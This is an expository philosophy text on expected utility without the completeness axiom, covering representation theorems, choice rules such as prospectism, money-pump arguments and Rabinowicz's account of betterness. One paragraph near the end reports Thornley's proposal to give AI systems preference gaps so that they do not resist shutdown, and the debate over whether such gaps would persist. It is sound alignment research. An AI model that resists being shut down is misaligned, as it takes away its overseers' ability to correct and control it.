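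Von Neumann and Morgenstern already doubted the completeness axiom and mentioned using several utility scales at once. McCarthy and colleagues credit Robert Aumann with the first systematic theory of expected utility without completeness, in 1962. Aumann showed that, under certain conditions, a single utility function can be consistent with all of an agent's preferences. But a single function ranks every pair of gambles, so it doesn't show which pairs the agent leaves unranked. A set of utility functions that represents the preferences does show this, because for each unranked pair, two functions in the set rank the gambles differently.

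For finitely many outcomes, an ordering has a representing set if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

- it is reflexive and transitive;
- it satisfies Independence;
- it is continuous, in that if the agent weakly prefers each gamble in one converging sequence to the corresponding gamble in another, the agent also weakly prefers the first limit to the second.

These are the usual axioms without completeness. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the result for prizes that form a compact metric space, such as all sums of money from zero to a million dollars.

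Nau (2006) gives a geometric proof in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*. The proof represents each gamble as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. Subtracting gamble Q's list from gamble P's gives the direction from Q to P, which shows how much each outcome's probability rises or falls when the agent exchanges Q for P.

Independence implies that only the direction of an exchange matters. If the agent weakly prefers P to Q, they also weakly prefer the result of any other exchange in the direction from Q to P, whatever its starting point or size. Transitivity implies that two acceptable exchanges in a row make an acceptable exchange. The preferred directions therefore form a *convex cone*, a set that contains every sum and positive multiple of its members. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary.

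Each utility function separates the directions that lower expected utility from those that don't. If a direction lies outside the cone, one can always draw a flat boundary between it and the cone. That boundary corresponds to a utility function on which the outside direction lowers expected utility but no preferred direction does. So whenever the agent does not weakly prefer P to Q, at least one function in the set gives P a lower expected utility than Q.

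The more preferences an agent has, the wider the cone and the smaller the set of utility functions. If the ordering is complete, the cone fills half of the space, and only one utility function remains, up to the choice of zero and unit.

In the holiday case, the two preferences generate a narrow cone made up of the direction from *a* to *a+*, the direction from *b* to *b+*, and their combinations. With a fair coin, the direction from Y to X is half of one plus half of the other, so it lies in the cone. With a biased coin, exchanging Y for X also moves some probability from one destination to the other, so the direction lies outside the cone unless the traveller has further preferences that widen it.

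The representing set is unique only up to certain changes. If P does at least as well as Q on two utility functions, it also does so on any weighted average of them, so adding the average to the set does not change the ordering. The ordering alone therefore does not determine what share of the utility functions give one act a higher value than another.

The theorem can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. Dubra and colleagues left open whether it holds for *simple* lotteries, which have only finitely many possible prizes, when the prizes come from an arbitrary set. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, proved that it holds if the set of prizes is countable and fails if it is uncountable. McCarthy and colleagues found a similar division in a more general setting, using a slightly different continuity axiom. They also showed that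 the theorem holds again if we add a condition they call countable domination. This condition requires a countable list of preferences such that the difference in value behind any other preference is at most a finite multiple of the difference behind some preference on the list. These complications don't affect the traveller's example, because it has only four trips.

If an agent's ordering of gambles satisfies the three conditions, the agent already has every preference that the utility functions share, including the preference for X over Y. If the agent has a gap between X and Y, considered simply as gambles, no set of utility functions represents their ordering. The coherent completions all still rank X above Y, but that preference is an addition to the agent's ordering.

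### What fails without continuity

Suppose a traveller compares gambles first by the chance of surviving the trip and uses the discount only to break ties. The traveller prefers *a+* to *a*, but would rather have *a* for certain than *a+* with any risk of death. This ordering is complete and satisfies Independence.

No utility function fits this ordering. If *a* has a higher expected utility than *a+* combined with a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, a one-in-a-million risk, and so on without end, then u(*a*) can't be lower than u(*a+*). But the preference for the discount requires it to be lower. So the ordering has no coherent completions, which makes it trivially true both that all of them rank X above Y and that all of them rank Y above X. Anyone arguing from agreement among completions therefore has to show first that a coherent completion exists. Aumann thought the full continuity condition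 too strong, but the weaker one he adopted also excludes orderings of this type.

Incomplete preferences can violate the usual continuity axiom even if nothing is infinitely valuable. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995), in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, give an example with three prizes. The worst has a utility of 0, the best has a utility of 1, and the middle prize can have any utility strictly between them. The agent prefers one gamble to another if it has higher expected utility on every one of these utility functions, so the agent prefers the best prize to the middle one and the middle one to the worst. The axiom then requires the agent to prefer some gamble between the best and worst prizes to the middle prize, if the chance of the best is high enough but short of certainty. No such gamble exists here. A 99% chance of the best prize has an expected utility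 of 0.99, but one of the functions gives the middle prize 0.995, and the same problem arises for any other chance below 100%. Seidenfeld and colleagues replace the axiom with a condition on limits, which this agent satisfies.

### Higher in every completion, or only in some

The agent in that example prefers one option to another only if the first scores strictly higher on every utility function. The representation theorem defines weak preference first, which leads to a different test for strict preference. The agent strictly prefers P to Q if P scores at least as high as Q on every function in the set and higher on at least one.

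With a fair coin, X passes both tests, but with the p = 0.55 coin from the earlier example, the tests give different results. X then has the higher expected utility in every completion except the one with d = 10, where the acts tie. Doody's version of the completions view requires a preference only if every completion has it, so it does not require a preference for X. It does not make the traveller indifferent either, since the other completions rank X higher. On the weaker test, the traveller prefers X.

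The weaker test fits better with the usual definitions of preference. If X ranks at least as high as Y in every completion, the traveller presumably finds X at least as desirable as Y. Since Y does not rank at least as high as X in every completion, the traveller doesn't find Y at least as desirable as X. The traveller would then strictly prefer X to Y, because strict preference is defined as weak preference in one direction only.

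The stricter test has an advantage when the representing functions stand for different people, or for different beliefs as well as values. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider two people who disagree about both probabilities and utilities but agree that one particular prize is better than another. They look for a single pair of probabilities and utilities that preserves every preference the two people share. If a preference counts as shared only when both people hold it strictly, the only such pairs are the two people's own. If it also counts when one person holds it strictly and the other is indifferent, no pair preserves every shared preference.

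No compromise exists because averaging two such pairs doesn't generally produce another. In one of Seidenfeld and colleagues' examples, one person gives a state a probability of 0.1 and a certain prize a utility of 0.1, and the other gives them 0.3 and 0.4. Averaging their expected utilities gives the prize a utility of 0.325 in that state and about 0.231 in the other, so the prize no longer has a single utility. The flat boundaries of the geometric proof therefore help little in finding such pairs, and Seidenfeld and colleagues instead adapt Szpilrajn's method, filling gaps one at a time while preserving the other axioms. In the coin example, only the utilities are in dispute, so this problem does not arise.

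### Filling the gap differently on heads and tails

The theorems about gambles represent an act as a list of chances. Bales and colleagues doubt that only chances matter, which is a reason to consider the states too. Nau does this with acts that assign a lottery to each state. He obtains, from the basic axioms alone, a set of functions that may give an outcome different utilities on heads and tails.

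With functions like these, the comparison of destinations need not cancel. Suppose a function favours Peru on heads and the Galápagos on tails:

| | *a* | *a+* | *b* | *b+* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on heads | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Utility on tails | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

X leads to *a+* on heads and *b+* on tails, for an expected utility of 1. Y leads to *b* on heads and *a* on tails, for an expected utility of 10. Under the function with the two rows swapped, X gets 11 and Y gets 0. An ordering that takes both functions into account does not rank X against Y, even though both functions always rank the sweetened version of a trip above the plain one.

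Nau shows that *state-independence*, the standard axiom for expressing the traveller's lack of interest in the coin, is too weak to exclude such functions when preferences are incomplete. The axiom requires that a preference between two fixed lotteries in one state with a positive probability carry over to every other state. This is enough when preferences are complete, because the traveller ranks Peru and the Galápagos on heads and must rank them the same way on tails. When preferences are incomplete, there may be few to carry over. Suppose an agent compares acts by every combination of one admissible utility function for heads and another for tails. They then have the same preferences and the same gaps on both sides of the coin. That ordering satisfies Independence, continuity and state-independence, but it still does not rank X against Y.

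Nau then strengthens state-independence so that functions with a single utility for each outcome suffice to represent the ordering. X has higher expected utility than Y on every such function, because the utilities of the destinations cancel in the comparison. Someone who thinks there is a gap between X and Y can therefore accept Independence for acts and reject only the stronger axiom. But they would also have to accept a gap between Y, which leads to Peru on heads and the Galápagos on tails, and its mirror image, which leads to the Galápagos on heads and Peru on tails. The traveller could not be indifferent between those two acts, even though the coin is fair and the traveller does not care how it lands.

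## Choosing when the completions disagree

With a fair coin, every coherent completion ranks X above Y. If the coin has a three-in-five chance of landing heads, some completions may rank Y higher, but the traveller still has to book one package. Two simple rules for such cases usually permit the same acts, but they can differ once the agent has three options.

### Maximality and prospectism

**Maximality** permits an act if the agent prefers no available rival to it.

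Hare's **prospectism** instead requires that an act come top, alone or tied, in at least one coherent completion.

Hare offers prospectism as one of two ways to extend standard decision theory. The other is deferentialism, which lets agents defer to the preferences they would have if they knew all the facts.

To compare maximality with prospectism, suppose that an agent prefers one act to another exactly when every coherent completion ranks it higher. Prospectism then never permits an act that maximality forbids, because if an act is at the top of some completion, no other act ranks higher than it in all of them. With only two acts, X and Y, the rules always agree, because if Y is at the top of no completion, X ranks higher in every one and the agent prefers X. In the fair coin case, both rules therefore require X.

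This agreement depends on assuming that the agent prefers one act to another whenever every completion ranks it higher. Someone who thinks the traveller has a gap between X and Y can apply maximality and permit both acts, whereas prospectism forbids Y whatever the traveller's attitude to the acts themselves.

Prospectism resembles an older rule by the philosopher Isaac Levi. In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi denies that an agent's values always form a single ranking. People often have to choose before they have settled a conflict between their values, and he holds that a rational choice then need not be optimal, only "admissible". Roughly, an option is admissible if it is best on at least one of the rankings the agent is undecided between. Hare gets his rankings by completing an incomplete ordering, while Levi starts with a set of rankings, which can contain more information than an incomplete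 ordering does.

### An option that is never the best

*Of marbles and matchsticks* (Lederman 2023) describes a collector, Mira, who has five matchsticks and five marbles. She can keep what she has, give up two marbles for four matchsticks, or give up two matchsticks for four marbles. Written as (change in matchsticks, change in marbles), these options are (0,0), (4,−2) and (−2,4). She has no preference between any two of them, but she is not indifferent between them either.

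Mira always wants more matchsticks and more marbles, and at this scale each extra item is worth as much to her as the last of its kind. A completion therefore gives a bundle (x,y) of x matchsticks and y marbles the utility vx + wy, where v and w are the positive values of one matchstick and one marble.

| Value of a matchstick (v) | Value of a marble (w) | (0,0) | (4,−2) | (−2,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
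| 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 10 |

Neither trade beats (0,0) in every completion. In the bottom row, the trade for matchsticks is worse than keeping everything, and in the top row, the trade for marbles is worse. So maximality permits Mira to refuse both.

Prospectism does not permit choosing (0,0), because no completion ranks it at the top. The utilities of the two trades are 4v − 2w and −2v + 4w, which add up to 2v + 2w. That sum is positive, so at least one of the trades has a utility above zero, whatever the values of v and w.

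The result depends on which completions count. If every complete ordering of the three bundles counted, some would put (0,0) first, since Mira has no preferences among them. In general, when a menu is finite and every ordering that preserves the agent's preferences counts, the two rules permit the same options. The rules differ here only because Mira values the items at a constant rate. Someone who minded losing an item three times as much as they enjoyed gaining one could give each trade a utility of 4 − 6 = −2, which would put (0,0) first.

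### Whether Mira may refuse both trades

Levi's rule forbids Mira to keep what she has, because no way of settling the conflict supports refusing both trades. If marbles matter more to her, she can refuse the matchsticks, but she should then take the trade for marbles. The reverse holds if matchsticks matter more.

One complaint is that this makes permissibility depend on the menu in a strange way. Under prospectism, Mira may refuse the trade for matchsticks if it is the only offer, and the same goes for the trade for marbles. But when both are on offer, she may not refuse both. Adding a better option to a menu often makes an old one impermissible, but Mira prefers neither trade to what she has. Prospectism also doesn't specify which trade she should have made if she refuses both.

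A defender of Levi can reply that Mira may be required to take one of the trades without being required to take any particular one. The second offer also changes her situation, because it removes her only justification for refusing the first. Levi explicitly applies his criterion to the options that the decision maker recognises as available, so he accepts some dependence on the menu. That dependence is limited. An act that ranks highest in a completion still does so when other options are removed, so shortening a menu never makes a permissible choice impermissible.

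Doody gives a case in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* that supports Levi's view. A diner who cares about taste and health can have apple pie, blueberries or cantaloupe cake. The pie is the most delicious and least healthy, and the blueberries are the reverse. The cake is only slightly more delicious than the blueberries and slightly healthier than the pie. Suppose the pie scores 10 for taste and 0 for health, the blueberries 0 and 10, and the cake 1 and 1. However the diner weighs taste against health, the pie or the blueberries will score at least 5, and the cake will score 1. Yet the cake scores higher than the pie if taste has less than a tenth of the weight, and higher than the blueberries if health has less than a tenth. So maximality permits the cake, which seems too lenient.

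The case is less clear if the cake scores 4.9 for both taste and health. It now looks like a sensible compromise, but prospectism still forbids it because no weighting ranks it first. If both scores rise to 5, it ties for first when taste and health have equal weight, and prospectism permits it.

Doody uses the dessert case to show that an incomplete ordering can leave out part of an agent's state of mind. The diner's ordering contains only three gaps, so it does not record that every admissible weighting puts some other dessert above the cake. When we know which weightings an agent is undecided between, as with Mira and the diner, Levi's rule uses information that maximality does not use. But if we know only that the agent has gaps, we have no basis for forbidding an option when the agent prefers no other option to it.

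### Peterson's money pump

Both rules are open to an objection about sequences of choices. In *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* (2015), Peterson argues that prospectism permits an agent to make a series of trades that the agent knows in advance will lead to a sure loss. As Kaivanto sets the argument out, the agent starts with *a+* and receives three offers:

1. The agent may swap *a+* for *b*. Some completion ranks *b* above *a+*, so prospectism permits the swap.
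2. The agent may swap *b* for *a*. A different completion ranks *a* above *b*, so prospectism permits this swap too.
3. The agent may pay a small fee to swap *a* for *a+*. The agent prefers *a+* to *a* by more than the fee, so the trade is an improvement.

The agent ends up with *a+* and has lost the fee. No single completion supports both of the first two swaps, because it would have to rank *b* above *a+* and *a* above *b*, and therefore *a* above *a+*. So the agent has to act on one completion for the first swap and on another for the second.

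Maximality permits the same trades, because each offer involves only two options and the agent never swaps one for another it prefers less. However, neither rule requires the first two swaps, so the agent might just as well keep *a+* or stop at *b*. Gustafsson and Espinoza call this type of pump "non-forcing".

The argument also assumes that the agent judges each offer separately. If the agent compared whole plans, both rules would forbid making all three trades, because keeping *a+* is better in every completion than ending up with *a+* minus the fee. Foresight can also block the first trade, since an agent who expects to accept the later offers will see that swapping *a+* for *b* means paying the fee for nothing. The loss is still possible if the agent swaps expecting to keep *b* and then picks *a* after all. To prevent that, the agent would have to keep choosing by the completion that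 justified the first swap.

Peterson mentions a reply by Nicolas Espinoza, who suggests never swapping unless the new option is equal in value or strictly better. This stops the pump at the first offer, but it can also prevent the agent from reaching a better option. Suppose the agent holds *a* and can reach *a+* only by swapping *a* for *b* and then *b* for *a+*. An agent with this status quo bias refuses the first swap and keeps *a*.

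### Counting the completions

Kaivanto's *ensemble prospectism*, published in 2017, blocks the money pump by treating each completion's ranking as a ballot and choosing by a voting method. One method he considers is the Borda count, which, with three options, gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. The three tie-free completions of the preference for *a+* over *a* differ only in where they place *b*.

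| Trip | Points when *b* is first | Points when *b* is second | Points when *b* is third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a+* | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| *b* | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| *a* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent must now keep *a+* when someone offers *b*, so the money pump never starts. Kaivanto adds that the agent must not change voting rules between trades or break ties at random, because either could make the cycle of trades possible again.

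The list of options has to stay fixed as well, because the totals depend on it. Suppose the agent learns of two even better versions of the Galápagos trip. There are now five trips and five tie-free completions, and first place earns four points. The total for *b* is 10 and the total for *a+* is 7, so the agent should swap *a+* for *b*. If the agent instead learns of two versions worse than *a*, the total for *a* is 13 and the total for *b* is 10, so the agent should swap *b* for *a*. An agent who redid the count after learning of new trips could therefore be required by the rule to make swaps that lose money in the way Peterson describes.

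Kaivanto also argues that choosing *a+* over *b* gives better than even odds of getting the option with the higher utility. He compares the choice to a puzzle in which someone sees one of two unknown numbers and has to guess whether it is the larger. The guesser can draw a random threshold and guess "larger" if the visible number exceeds it. When the threshold falls between the two numbers, the guess is always right, and otherwise it is right half the time. In the holiday case, *a* acts as the threshold, and in one of the three completions it falls between *a+* and *b*.

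This argument treats the choice as an inference about preferences that the agent doesn't yet know. It suits a traveller who has a ranking but hasn't discovered it, if there is some reason to think the possible rankings equally likely. If the gap is genuine, there is no hidden ranking to infer. Ensemble prospectism then avoids the pump by giving the traveller a complete ordering to act on, though defenders of gaps hoped to avoid needing one.

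### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tries to show in two stages that an agent with gaps can be forced into a loss. His argument uses *sourings*, the reverse of sweetenings. The option *a−* is a slightly worse version of *a*, and *a−−* is slightly worse than *a−*. He assumes that if a gap survives a souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other.

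In the first stage, the agent can keep *a* or give it up for a later choice between *a−* and *b*. Giving up *a* and then choosing *a−* is irrational, since the agent could have kept *a* for free. Gustafsson holds that if a sequence of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. The second choice can't be, because *a* is no longer available by then and the agent does not prefer *b* to *a−*, so the first must be. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later. It follows that giving up *a* is irrational even if the agent later picks *b*.

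Rabinowicz argues that a sequence of two choices can be irrational even though neither choice is. One completion of the agent's preferences supports giving up *a* for *b*, and another supports taking *a−* over *b*, but none supports both choices. Gustafsson replies that a prohibition on the sequence would never guide the agent, who makes choices one at a time and would never reach a moment at which a choice was wrong.

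In the second stage, this caution works against the agent, who holds *a* and knows that four offers may follow. Accepting any offer ends the series.

| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a−* | Offer 2 |
| 2 | *a−−* | Offer 3 |
| 3 | *b* | Offer 4 |
| 4 | *b−* | Keep *a* |

The agent reasons backwards from offer 4, where they might choose either *b−* or *a* because there is a gap between them. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks ending up with *b−* instead of *b*, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to *b*, so caution requires them to accept *b*. Offer 2 is then in effect a choice between *a−−* and *b*, which also have a gap between them. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks ending up with *a−−* instead of *a−*, and cannot lead to anything the agent prefers to *a−*. So caution requires the agent to accept *a−* at offer 1, although they would have kept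 *a* by refusing every offer.

Unlike Peterson's pump, this one leaves the agent no rational way to avoid the loss, if Gustafsson's assumptions hold. But it requires much more foresight, because the agent has to know the whole series of offers and predict what they would do at each one. The argument also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force a loss in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson doesn't think that completeness requires people to store a ranking of everything. An agent only needs a way to reach a ranking when a comparison comes up, just as a calculator can add two numbers without storing the sum of every pair.

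### Sticking to past choices

Gustafsson's most contested assumption is *separability*, the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still available. He argues that once *a* is no longer available, having turned it down is a sunk cost and gives the agent no reason to avoid *a−*.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), rejects this assumption. He proposes that agents never choose anything they prefer less than an option they have already turned down. In Gustafsson's series, an agent who has refused *a−* will not accept *a−−*, and one who has refused *b* will not accept *b−*. Under this policy, refusing offer 1 can lead only to *a* or *b*. Neither is worse than *a−* and one is better, so a cautious agent would refuse.

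The policy never makes agents act against their preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agents foresee the offers and their own later choices. Such an agent gives up *a* only if a later option is not worse than *a*, and the policy then tells them to take that option. It works as a tie-breaker between options that the agent doesn't rank. An agent with circular preferences, however, may have to choose an option over one they prefer in order to stick to a plan.

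Thornley disagrees with John Wentworth and David Lorell about whether repeated trading pushes an artificial agent to complete its preferences. He had proposed using preference gaps to design AI systems that do not resist being shut down, but in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that such gaps would tend to disappear. They model an agent with gaps as two people who share a pizza and receive random offers of other toppings, which either can veto. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can get stuck with mushroom. They could agree beforehand to give up each veto with a certain probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is then from mushroom to pepperoni, which both welcome, so Wentworth and Lorell conclude that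 an agent with such gaps has an incentive to complete its preferences. As they acknowledge, their traders consider future offers when making the agreement but ignore them while trading, though a designer or a training process could supply the missing foresight. Thornley's agents plan ahead throughout, so they could accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni and keep their gaps. The argument for completion is therefore strongest for agents that compare each offer only with what they already have.

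Levi rejects arguments from sequences of trades more generally. In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), he argues that they fail to show that preferences must not be circular. He accepts arguments from sure loss only when they concern choices made at a single time. Rabinowicz questions this in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) and takes a position between Levi's and Gustafsson's. He thinks such arguments support only the conditional conclusion that agents who want to be able to make their decisions separately and safely had better satisfy the constraints. On this view, a traveller who can't coordinate choices over time has a practical reason to rank Peru against the Galápagos, but a traveller who can follow a plan may leave them unranked.

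## Betterness as preference in every permissible ordering

Rabinowicz argues that X is the better act, and his argument depends on an account of what "better" means. A rule that requires a traveller to choose X does not by itself show that X is better, just as a practical reason to rank Peru against the Galápagos does not make either trip better.

### Better as what one ought to prefer

*Fitting-attitude theories* explain value by the attitudes people ought to have. For example, they hold that a person is admirable because it is fitting to admire them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*). Some philosophers think instead that admiration is fitting because the person is admirable. Defenders can answer that the reasons for admiring someone lie in their courage or skill, and that to call them admirable is only to say that there are such reasons.

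The relevant attitude for comparisons is preference. Franz Brentano proposed in 1889 that one good is better than another if it is correct to prefer it. *Value Relations* (Rabinowicz 2008) develops this idea by defining an item i as *better* than an item j if one ought to prefer i to j, and the two as *equally good* if one ought to be indifferent between them.

The "ought" in this definition applies only to people who know what both items are like, and the reasons behind it must come from the items themselves. If an uncle offers to pay a traveller for preferring a weekend in a motel to a trip to Peru, the traveller has a reason to acquire that preference, but the offer doesn't improve the motel. A preference also can't be defined as a judgement that one item is better, because the definition of betterness would then be circular. In the 2008 paper, Rabinowicz treats a preference as a disposition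 to choose one item over another after weighing the reasons.

Brentano's proposal covers only the preferences people ought to have. In 2004 Joshua Gert added the preferences they *may* have. One traveller may prefer the Galápagos for its giant tortoises and another may prefer Peru for its Inca ruins, without either making a mistake. Gert used this idea to explain *parity*, Ruth Chang's term for items that are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. In Rabinowicz's simpler version of Gert's explanation, two items are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one.

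### Why the model uses whole orderings

Gert's own model gives each item a range of permissible strengths of preference. One item is better than another if the weakest permissible preference for the first is stronger than the strongest permissible preference for the second.

Rabinowicz shows that no such ranges fit the holiday case. The range for *a+* would have to lie entirely above the range for *a*, and the range for *b+* entirely above the range for *b*. If the range for *a* reaches at least as high as the range for *b*, then the range for *a+* also lies entirely above the range for *b*, so *a+* is better than *b*. If the range for *b* reaches higher, *b+* is better than *a* by the same reasoning. But in the holiday case, *a+* is not better than *b*, and *b+* is not better than *a*.

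The model fails because it treats each item separately. The ranges for *a* and *a+* ought to overlap, since someone keen on the Galápagos may favour even the plain trip more strongly than someone else favours the sweetened one. But no single traveller may favour the plain trip more than the sweetened one. To express this, we need to specify which combinations of preferences are permissible.

Rabinowicz therefore starts with *K*, the class of all permissible preference orderings of the items. He assumes that *K* contains at least one ordering and that weak preference is reflexive and transitive in each ordering. He then defines the value relations by what the orderings in *K* have in common.

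| Relation between i and j | Condition on the orderings in K |
|---|---|
| i is better than j | i ranks above j in every ordering |
| i and j are equally good | i and j tie in every ordering |
| i and j are incommensurable | neither is better, and they are not equally good |
| i and j are on a par | i ranks above j in some ordering, and j above i in another |
| i and j are radically incomparable | every ordering has a gap between i and j |

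Rabinowicz's own term for the last relation is "incomparable". A possible example is a person and a state of affairs, since it makes little sense to prefer either to the other or to be indifferent between them. Radically incomparable items and items on a par are all incommensurable, but incommensurable items need not be either.

In the holiday case, every ordering in K has to rank *a+* above *a* and *b+* above *b*. If K contains both the Galápagos-first and the Peru-first ordering, each Galápagos trip is on a par with each Peru trip.

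This analysis reverses the procedure for building completions. It starts with the permissible orderings and derives the incomplete ordering of value from what they share. On this view, betterness consists in agreement among all the permissible orderings, so no further argument is needed to show that such agreement makes an item better. The difficult question is which orderings are permissible.

The orderings in K also differ from ways of making a vague word precise. Suppose some rank the Galápagos trip higher and others rank Peru higher. On Rabinowicz's account, it is then false that the Galápagos trip is better, because it is permissible to prefer Peru. If the orderings were ways of making a vague word precise, the claim would be neither true nor false.

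### Fifteen possible relations

A person can have four attitudes towards a pair of items: a preference for the first, a preference for the second, indifference or a gap. At least one must be permissible, and any combination might be, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. Betterness, worseness, equal goodness and radical incomparability each have only one permissible attitude. Parity covers four relations, because both preferences must be permissible, while indifference and a gap may or may not be.

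Some of the fifteen types may have no real instances. For example, there may be no two items where preferring either one is permissible but indifference is not. Rabinowicz reports a joking counterexample from David Braddon-Mitchell: one may prefer analytic philosophy to continental philosophy, or the reverse, but it seems irrational to be indifferent between them.

One of the relations without a familiar name matters for comparing acts. Suppose the airline adds a free magazine to the Peru trip. It may be permissible to care slightly about the magazine or not to care, but not to prefer the trip without it. The trip with the magazine then ranks higher in some permissible orderings and ties in the others. It is not better than the plain trip, because one need not prefer it, but the trips are not equally good either, because one may prefer it. They therefore count as incommensurable, even though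 preferring the plain trip is impermissible.

Chang's definition would put these two trips on a par. Rabinowicz finds that implausible because the relation between them is asymmetric. He says instead that the trip with the magazine is *at least as good* as the other, and he redefines that phrase to mean "ranks at least as high in every permissible ordering". The phrase therefore no longer means "better or equally good".

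If the permissible orderings are the completions considered earlier, then with the coin that has a 0.55 chance of heads, X is also at least as good as Y but not better, because the two acts tie in one of these orderings. With a fair coin, the acts do not tie in any of them.

### Why betterness is transitive

If i is better than j and j is better than k, then every permissible ordering ranks i above j and j above k. Each ordering is transitive, so each ranks i above k, and i is therefore better than k.

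If i is better than k, and k and j are equally good, then i is better than j. This is because i ranks above k in every permissible ordering, and k and j tie in every one, so i ranks above j in every one. The argument about X and Y uses this result.

Parity is not transitive. In the holiday case, *a+* is on a par with *b*, and *b* is on a par with *a*, but *a+* is better than *a*.

Agreement among almost all the orderings isn't transitive either. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, call one item "almost better" than another if it ranks higher in nearly all permissible orderings. This relation can be cyclic. Suppose there are ten items and ten permissible orderings. The first ordering ranks the items from 1 down to 10, and each later one moves the top item of the previous ordering to the bottom. Item 1 then ranks above item 2 in nine of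 the ten orderings, item 2 ranks above item 3 in nine, and so on, but item 10 ranks above item 1 in nine.

The proportion can also be misleading in the holiday case. Eleven of the thirteen completions rank *a+* above *b*, so if all thirteen were permissible, this measure would count the discounted Galápagos trip as nearly better than Peru. But the count depends only on how many ways the four trips can be ordered, so it would be the same whether the discount was one dollar or a thousand. The case for X doesn't rely on a proportion, since it requires X to rank higher in every permissible ordering.

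### Adding a third act

K contains orderings of acts as well as outcomes, so to show that X is better than Y, Rabinowicz has to connect the value of an act with the value of its outcomes. Independence would do this if an act's value depended only on its possible outcomes and their chances. But many people reject that axiom because of Allais's examples, so Rabinowicz looks for weaker premises.

He adds a third act, Z, which gives the same two outcomes as Y but on opposite sides of the coin:

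| | S1 (heads) | S2 (tails) |
|---|---|---|
| X | *a+* | *b+* |
| Y | *b* | *a* |
| Z | *a* | *b* |

X is better than Z by Dominance, because *a+* is better than *a* and *b+* is better than *b*. Rabinowicz uses a second principle to compare Y with Z.

According to **Switch**, two acts are equally good if swapping one act's outcomes between two equally probable states produces the other.

Swapping Y's outcomes between heads and tails gives Z, so Y and Z are equally good. X is better than Z, so it is also better than Y.

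Switch applies only if the states have no value of their own, as in the holiday case. Switch would be wrong for someone who had promised a friend that they would visit Peru if the coin landed heads.

Switch is less demanding than it may appear, because it compares only acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. It doesn't determine how to trade a higher chance of one prize against a lower chance of another, or whether a prize deserves extra weight for being certain. Repeated exchanges extend it to any rearrangement of outcomes among equally probable states.

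Orri Stefánsson suggested to Rabinowicz a principle that would give the result in one step. Under this principle, one act is better than another if it would have a better outcome in every state once the other act's outcomes in two equally probable states were swapped. This assumes less than Stochastic Dominance, but Rabinowicz considers it ad hoc. He prefers to separate Dominance from Switch, so that a critic has to say which is wrong.

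Most critics will reject Switch. Someone who thinks an act can be better only if it has a better outcome in some state accepts Dominance but has to deny that Y and Z are equally good. Rabinowicz therefore needs a reason for Switch that such a critic could accept.

### Whether Y and Z lead to the same outcomes

One might also object that Switch doesn't apply, because Y and Z don't lead to the same outcomes. In the simplest version of this objection, a trip to Peru after heads is a different outcome from a trip to Peru after tails. Rabinowicz answers that a description of an outcome can leave out whatever doesn't affect its value, and here the way the coin lands doesn't affect it.

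In a more serious version, how good an outcome is may depend on what might have happened instead. Losing a bet, for example, may be worse if one could have won a fortune. But Y and Z do not differ in this respect. Under either act, a traveller who ends up in Peru would have gone to the Galápagos if the coin had landed the other way.

They do differ in what the traveller could have had by choosing another act. If the coin lands tails and the traveller has chosen Z, they get the plain trip to Peru, when X would have given them the same trip at a discount. If it lands heads and they have chosen Y, they again get the plain trip to Peru, but X would have given them *a+* and Z would have given them *a*, and neither is better than *b*. The traveller has more to regret in the first case, so the same trip may be worse for them there, and likewise for the Galápagos. If so, Z is worse than Y, and X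 could be better than Z without being better than Y.

Rabinowicz replies by adding a fourth act, U, which improves on Y in both states just as X improves on Z:

| | S1 (heads) | S2 (tails) |
|---|---|---|
| X | *a+* | *b+* |
| Y | *b* | *a* |
| Z | *a* | *b* |
| U | *b+* | *a+* |

Now a traveller who chooses Y always misses a discount on the trip they get, just as one who chooses Z does. Y and Z no longer differ in what the traveller could regret, so Switch applies and X is better than Y.

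Anders Herlitz objected that this shows X to be better only when all four acts are available, whereas Hare's case has two. Rabinowicz agrees, if an act's value can depend on what else the agent could have done. When only X and Y are available, the traveller has nothing to regret, because neither act ever leads to a better trip than the other. Adding U gives the traveller a reason to regret Y but not X. Someone who takes regret seriously could therefore say that X is better than Y among the four acts partly because of U, and that this has no bearing on the original pair.

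The four-act case still counts against the claim that X can never be better than Y, since that claim applies whatever other acts are available. For the original case, Rabinowicz assumes that missed alternatives do not affect the value of an outcome. This assumption is reasonable for Hare's traveller, who cares only about the trip and the discount.

### Ordinal distance

The argument from Switch may not persuade someone who insists on comparing the acts state by state. Rabinowicz's second argument does compare them this way. For each permissible ordering, he asks which act does better on each side of the coin and by how much. We consider only complete orderings for now, because orderings with gaps raise a separate difficulty.

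In the Galápagos-first ordering, the trips rank *a+*, *a*, *b+*, *b*. If the coin lands heads, X gives *a+* and Y gives *b*, which favours X. If it lands tails, X gives *b+* and Y gives *a*, which favours Y. Since *a+* and *b* are at the two ends of the ordering, with *a* and *b+* between them, heads favours X more than tails favours Y.

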